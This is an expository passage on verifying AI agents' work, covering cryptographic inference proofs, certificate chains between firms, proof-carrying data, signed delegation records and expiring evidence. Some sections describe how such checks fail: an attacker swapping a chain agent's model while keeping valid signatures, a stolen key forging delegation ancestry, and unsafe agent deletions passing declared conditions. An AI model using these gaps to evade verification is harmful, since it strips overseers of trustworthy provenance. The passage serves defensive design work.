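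The prover must account for every intermediate value in the computation as well as the answer. These values can take up far more space than the model. For one fine-tuning step (a small update to the model's parameters) on a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, so it has to handle one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte chip. The prover must also commit to this data. For a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients, committing and proving took 463 seconds on a server processor.

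Xia and colleagues found that no single step always takes the most time. When they doubled zkLLM's input from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the share of time spent calculating intermediate values rose from 32% to 44%, while the share spent opening commitments fell from 36% to 26%. In the fine-tuning tests, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds for both 64 and 2,048 tokens, so a provider spends less time per token on this step when the text is longer.

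Because the work is spread over several parts, speeding up one part speeds up the whole proof by less. One system made sumcheck eight times as fast, but the whole proof became at most 1.64 times as fast. Xia and colleagues made four improvements to zkLLM's software, but the total time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0 because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Adding processors doesn't help much either, because they wait for data from memory. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) found that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads on a machine with 192 cores. Sanjaya and colleagues split the proof into linked parts, much as NanoZK does, so that different cores could work on them at the same time, which made proving up to 6.84 times as fast. When they produced the parts one after another instead, peak memory fell by a factor of up to 8.1.

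Checking these proofs can be slow. For the fine-tuning step with 2,048 tokens, proving took 253 seconds and checking took almost 40 seconds. Proving took about 11,000 times as long as the step itself, so the step took about 0.02 seconds. Anyone with the weights, the data and the same chip could redo the step long before the check finished, so such a proof is useful only to someone who can't have the weights or the data.

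### What providers sell

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered inference proofs. None let customers request an attested run through its ordinary interface, although the hardware exists. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning, which lets them recognise their own output later but gives outsiders no independent proof of where it came from.

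Ansari published in September 2026 but relied on company documents from 22 May, so the finding doesn't cover any later launch. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype, is the closest any of the four has come to a product. Ansari puts inference proofs in a category roughly five to ten years from deployment. That may be too pessimistic for occasional use, since a customer with one important question might well accept FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times.

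### When a certificate costs less than redoing the work

Suppose a provider delivers 10,000 answers from GPT-2, each involving 64 tokens. On a 192-core machine, Sanjaya and colleagues needed 0.09455 seconds to run the model on 64 tokens and 147.7 seconds to prove the run with zkGPT. Assume that these times hold for every answer, that a rerun gives exactly the same output, and that checking a proof takes no time.

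| Method | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Rerun all 10,000 answers | 16 minutes |
| Rerun a random 100 | 9.5 seconds |
| Prove all 10,000 answers | 17 days |
| Prove a random 100 | 4.1 hours |

An auditor who has the weights should rerun the model. If the weights are secret, the provider can commit to each run as it happens and later prove only the answers that the auditor picks. The table omits the overhead of committing. In one fine-tuning system, which reruns the sampled parts inside trusted hardware, recording the commitments slowed training by 11% to 36%. Proving only a sample also benefits a provider that uses the hollow models Gong and colleagues describe, so the auditor would need to test the model's quality too.

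A proof can still save computing time overall if many consumers would otherwise rerun the same answer. Let P be the time to produce the proof, V the time to check it and R the time for a rerun. With n consumers, the proof saves time if

P + n·V < n·R.

If checking took no time, the GPT-2 proof would be worth producing only if at least 1,563 consumers used the same answer. If checking took a tenth of a second, it would never be worth producing, because each consumer could rerun the model faster. A proof is more worthwhile when the computation is long and the check is quick. The factory's multiplier is an extreme example, since the solver finds it along with the answer, making it worthwhile even for one consumer.

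For formal proofs about code, the realistic alternative to checking a proof is writing one, not redoing the work. If the wholesaler redid the contractor's work, it would have a second invoicing program and still no proof that either was right. Checking a proof takes far less work than writing it. Even the Fermat proof, which took dozens of agents 11 days to produce, can be checked in six hours on one large machine. Whether a proof is worthwhile depends on the work of specifying what the program should do. That work is justified for a program that will issue invoices for years, especially when the old program already serves as the specification, but not for a script that runs once and whose output someone can inspect in a minute.

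Signatures take almost no computing time, and attestation takes far less than a cryptographic proof, so the main drawback of both is the risk of being deceived. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reputation or a financial bond may be enough for low-risk agents. If a wrong forecast would cost the wholesaler 200 euros and the contractor has posted a bond of 1,000 euros, a signed result is probably the better choice, as long as someone would notice the mistake.

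## Chains of several handoffs

The contractor may pass on part of the job. Suppose its agent hires a subcontractor's agent to collect the wholesaler's unpaid bills from three warehouses, and then prepares the payments itself. The wholesaler has its agreement with the contractor and may never learn that the subcontractor exists. Even if both agents deliver valid certificates, the two certificates together may not guarantee that the payments are right.

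### Two valid certificates that don't combine

The warehouses report bills 12, 7, 12 and 9. Bill 12 appears twice because two warehouses received a copy. The subcontractor merges the reports into one list and certifies that it lost none of the bills. The contractor's program then removes duplicates by comparing each number with the one before it. Its proof shows that if the list is sorted, the output contains each number on the list exactly once.

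The subcontractor's list is 12, 7, 12, 9. The two 12s are not adjacent, so the program removes nothing and the wholesaler pays bill 12 twice. Both certificates are valid, since the subcontractor kept every bill and the contractor's proof covers only sorted lists. With the list 7, 9, 12, 12, the program would have returned 7, 9, 12.

Two certificates combine only if the earlier one's guarantee implies the later one's assumption. Here, "no bill is missing" doesn't imply "the list is sorted". The wholesaler needs both, because a sorted list without bill 9 would leave a supplier unpaid.

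This gap is easy to close. The subcontractor could sort the list and prove that it did, or the contractor could check in one pass that no number is smaller than the one before. But someone has to notice the gap first, and a checker that looks at one certificate at a time will accept both. A separate check must confirm that one specification implies the other, and the wholesaler can do this only if it sees both.

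*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before and after it, and Lean checks the resulting chain. In a test with 18 unsafe actions, the system blocked 12, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Five of the six actions that got through were deletions within the declared limit. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and Koomullil had deliberately left the condition about recent changes out of the rules for moving files. The proofs held in all six cases, but the declared conditions didn't cover the harm.

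The two certificates must also be about the same list. *On Eliminating the Impossible with Dependent Types* (2026) presents a programming library that attaches proofs to the values that machines send each other. The library can't guarantee that the value received is the one sent, so it can't prove, for example, that a sorting algorithm spread over several machines finishes. Between firms, a hash solves most of this problem. The subcontractor includes the hash of its list in its certificate, and the contractor compares that hash with the hash of the list it received.

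### Passing the evidence along

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party in a longer chain verify the work of the party it hired. The contractor checks the subcontractor's work, uses it, and sends the wholesaler its own result with all the signed statements it collected. The wholesaler then verifies the contractor's work and confirms that the contractor properly verified the subcontractor's. Each party is liable to the one that hired it, so the wholesaler claims any loss from the contractor, which can then claim from the subcontractor.

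How far the wholesaler must trust the contractor depends on the evidence the contractor passes on. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, the middle agent signs a report that a subtask is complete with a quality score of 0.87. The client can't check that score, so it has to trust the middle agent's judgement, perhaps relying on a third party's certification of that agent's methods. If the contractor instead forwards the subcontractor's certificate, the wholesaler can run the checker itself and doesn't need to trust the contractor about what the certificate covers. The contractor may not want to forward it, because it could reveal who the subcontractor is.

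In a very long chain, nobody can expect the person at the start to audit the last agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. A firebreak settles who is liable, but it doesn't make the work easier to check.

### One proof for many statements

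Forwarding every certificate means that the evidence grows with the chain. Gopalakrishna, whose gateway checks that hidden amounts stay within limits, compared separate proofs with a single combined one:

| Statements | Combined size | Separate size | Time to check combined | Time to check separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 bytes | 1,344 bytes | 2.9 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 4 | 800 bytes | 2,688 bytes | 4.3 ms | 7.1 ms |
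| 8 | 864 bytes | 5,376 bytes | 7.4 ms | 14.2 ms |
| 16 | 928 bytes | 10,752 bytes | 13.7 ms | 28.5 ms |

Doubling the number of statements adds only 64 bytes to the combined proof, but combining statements saves little proving time. Sixteen statements take about 173 milliseconds to prove together and about 184 one at a time. Gopalakrishna therefore suggests producing combined proofs in the background, not while an agent is waiting for a tool.

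Separate proofs leave a more detailed record than a combined proof, because each handoff has its own entry. If a combined proof fails, the consumer knows only that something in it was wrong. To produce a combined proof, someone must also know all sixteen hidden amounts, or the owners of those amounts must compute the proof jointly. Firms that use such proofs to hide amounts from each other may not want either arrangement.

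A combined proof of this kind only joins its statements with "and". It would prove that the subcontractor lost no bills and that the contractor's program works on sorted lists, but the wholesaler would still pay bill 12 twice.

### Proofs that earlier proofs were checked

In *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*, Chiesa and Tromer (2010) consider a chain of three people. Alice computes y = F(x), Bob computes z = G(y), and Carol wants to know whether z = G(F(x)). If F doubles a number, G adds 1, and x is 5, then Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 11. Bob can prove that G(10) = 11, but Carol also needs to know that F(5) = 10. With ordinary proofs, she would need Alice's result and proof as well, and in a chain of a hundred computations she would need a hundred proofs.

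Bob can instead prove a single claim: "I have a number y and a proof that y = F(5), the checker accepts that proof, and G(y) = 11." The checker is itself a program, so Bob can prove that he ran it, like any other computation. Carol checks only Bob's proof. If she computes something from 11, her own proof can include the claim that she checked Bob's, and so on down the chain.

Chiesa and Tromer call this *proof-carrying data*. The system's designer chooses a rule for every step, and each message carries a short proof that the message and its whole history obey the rule. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt n)$-Bit Barrier* (2020) explains that the time to produce a proof depends only on the current step, and the time to check it depends only on the length of the message, so a message takes no longer to check after a thousand handoffs than after two.

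The idea builds on Valiant's *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* (2008), which deals with single long computations. A program that runs for months can stop at any point, supply a short proof of everything it has done so far, and update that proof as it continues. Chiesa and Tromer extended this to many parties that don't trust one another, but their construction gave each party a trusted signing device similar to a smart card.

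*Zecale* (2020) credits Ben-Sasson and colleagues with the first practical version, which used elliptic curves chosen so that proofs made with one are easy to check with another. Pickles, a later system of this kind, runs in the Mina blockchain. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes Pickles as one of the most mature such systems in use. *PCC* (2026) applies the method to delegated permissions, so the last agent in a chain can hold a proof that its permission is valid without learning the path the permission took.

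Proof-carrying data guarantees only what the designer's rule requires. If the rule requires only that each party ran the agreed program, one short proof will certify the whole computation even though it puts bill 12 on the payment list twice. To prevent this, the rule must also require the list to be sorted before the contractor's program runs. All the firms must also agree on the rule and use compatible proof software, which is much easier to arrange within one blockchain than among firms that have never dealt with each other.

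A bug in the checker also does more damage in a chain. If the checker accepts a false proof at the second step, every later proof builds on that false proof. Each party should therefore keep its own inputs and proofs in case someone has to find the error.

### One agent that nobody can verify

Many agents produce no proof of their computation, so an auditor can check their work only by running their models again. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) considers what happens when the auditor cannot do this for one agent in a chain.

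Suppose a human gives a task to the first of five agents, and the auditor can rerun every agent except the third. An attacker may have replaced the third agent's model, but its output would still carry a valid signature because the agent keeps its signing key. The auditor can confirm that the fourth and fifth agents correctly processed what they received, but not that the third agent's declared model produced the third output. By Zhou's theorem, the auditor therefore cannot verify that any later output came from a legitimate chain of computations that began with the human.

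The theorem assumes that the human is honest, the signatures are secure, and no other evidence shows which model the third agent ran. It follows almost immediately from these assumptions. It concerns where an output came from, not whether the output is correct. If the third agent's job was to sort the bills, the next agent can confirm that the list is sorted and complete, so it hardly matters which model did the sorting. The summary of supplier reviews can't be checked this way, so the wholesaler has more reason to care where it came from.

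To rerun an agent, the auditor needs the input that the previous agent signed. If nobody recorded that handoff, the auditor can't trace any later work back to the human.

Zhou proposes adding a checkpoint at the unverifiable agent. The checkpoint could be a human review, attested hardware, or a second run for comparison, but these aren't equivalent. Human approval of the third agent's output doesn't establish which model produced it, but it does give the chain a new starting point to which the auditor can trace later outputs.

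In Zhou's test with real language models, one of five agents had a valid certificate and declared the right model, but released text written by an attacker. Only a rerun exposed this, after the whole job had finished, which would have been too late to stop a payment.

Zhou also asked nine models to answer the same prompts repeatedly, with sampling randomness set as low as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers shared 98.7% of their characters on average, while Kimi K2.5's shared only 16.9%. Zhou recommends putting consistent models in the middle of a chain and less consistent ones at the end. These are old models, and Zhou reached them through a routing service. Cankaya found that much apparent randomness comes from hardware and software settings, so some of the difference may come from how the providers ran the models.

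Partial checks also become weaker along a chain. If an agent passes 200 reruns on randomly chosen prompts, Zhou's formula gives 99% confidence that it would fail on at most 2.3% of similar prompts. With five such agents in a row, up to 11.4% of jobs could include at least one failure, and confidence that all five limits hold may be as low as 95%.

### How much change a pipeline can absorb

Some steps pass small differences on to the next step. For example, a search system turns a question into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and rewording the question shifts those numbers. Koomullil calculates how large a shift can be before the whole pipeline's final decision might change.

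Each step needs two certified numbers. The *margin* m is how far the step's input can move without changing its decision. The *gain* g is the most by which the step can multiply a difference. The budget for the whole pipeline is the smallest of the values

mᵢ / (g₁ · g₂ · … · gᵢ₋₁),

with one value for each step i. For the first step, the value is just m₁.

For example, a three-step pipeline might have margins of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, with gains of 2 and 3 at the first two steps. Dividing each margin by the product of the gains before it gives 0.5, 0.8/2 = 0.4 and 1.2/6 = 0.2, so the budget is 0.2. A change of 0.19 grows to 0.38 and then to 1.14, which stays within every margin. A change of 0.25 grows to 0.5 and then to 1.5, which exceeds the last step's margin. The last step limits the pipeline even though it has the widest margin, because a change grows sixfold before reaching it.

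A yes-or-no decision can stop the growth. If a score stays on the same side of a threshold, the next step receives exactly the same input as before, so the gain is 0. In Koomullil's illustrative seven-step pipeline, the first step has a margin of 0.12, the second has a gain of 0, and the pipeline's budget is 0.12. The fourth step has a margin of only 0.08, but this doesn't lower the budget, because the second step has already removed any difference.

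Lean has checked the theorem for two steps. For longer pipelines, Koomullil has specified the theorem and the budget formula and written a short proof, but has not compiled one. Extending the result from two steps to many looks routine. Obtaining meaningful margins and gains is harder. The 0.12 limits how far the embedding may move, and only rewordings that someone has listed and measured are known to stay within such a limit. The certificates also cover only the calculations around a language model, not the model itself. And since the budget measures stability, it can be very large for a pipeline that always gives the same wrong answer.

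### Who delegated to whom

If the wrong payments go out, the wholesaler will want to know which firm released the faulty list and who hired that firm. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, design signed records to show both. Software at each firm, separate from the agent, signs a hash of every output. Each record also contains its position in the chain, a hash of the delegator's record, an expiry time and a one-time number.

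Suppose the contractor tries to hide its part by presenting a chain that runs straight from the wholesaler to the subcontractor. The subcontractor's record contains the hash of the contractor's record, which doesn't match the hash of the wholesaler's record. The subcontractor's record also lists its position as third, but the chain now has only two records. The same checks expose records moved from another chain, a parent's record changed later, and a replaced output.

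Someone who steals the subcontractor's key can defeat the simplest version by signing a harmful output and naming any firm as the parent, because computing the hash of that firm's record requires no secret. The firm then appears to have ordered work it knew nothing about. Arranging the hashes in a tree, as in the logs described earlier, doesn't prevent this. Liu and Yu propose that the parent also sign each handoff to another firm, so the thief would need the parent's key too.

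Having both signatures doesn't help if someone steals both keys or the two firms collude. A firm can also rewrite the part of a chain that lies entirely within its own systems. The records also don't guarantee that a verifier knows that an owner has just cancelled a key.

The extra signature requires the parent to be online during the handoff, but it adds little delay. In a local test with a real language model, tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with both signatures and 771 without any records. The verifier accepted all 30 valid chains and rejected a claim signed only with the child's key.

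### Certificates that go out of date

The factors 83 and 97 will always show that 8,051 is not prime, but a certificate that correctly records a warehouse's stock as 40 tonnes may be useless an hour after the count.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that redesign a plate for cooling a battery. The plate must stay at or below 40 °C, and a simplified calculation gives 39.44 °C for a version called G18. If another agent produces G19 while the simulation of G18 is running, the result is still evidence about G18, but the agents can't use it for G19. The official design may also change after the check but before an agent adopts the new version, so the agent must compare the current design with the one in the evidence immediately before it acts.

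The framework covers a single company, which controls all the version numbers. In a chain of firms, the contractor may not learn that the subcontractor's facts have changed.

An expiry time limits the damage from outdated evidence. Koomullil proposes a standard card of evidence with issue and expiry times, and lets each consumer set a maximum age. The suggested starting points are 30 days for answering questions within a company, 24 hours for clinical use and one hour for agents' actions. The card's consistency check ignores these times, so an expired card can still be labelled "certified", and the consumer's software has to check the dates. Policies can change too. In Gopalakrishna's system, each proof includes the version of the policy it satisfies, so a proof made under an old limit fails once the limit changes.

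In a chain of handoffs, a recent certificate can rest on old evidence without the recipient knowing. Suppose the subcontractor counts the stock at 9:00, and at 14:00 the contractor uses that count to certify that it can deliver 30 tonnes. A wholesaler that rejects anything more than an hour old will still accept the contractor's certificate at 14:30, when the count is five and a half hours old. To prevent this, each certificate should include the time of the oldest fact it relies on and the earliest expiry date among its inputs. The contractor could also have the warehouse reserve the 30 tonnes, so that the wholesaler relies on the warehouse's commitment rather than the old count.
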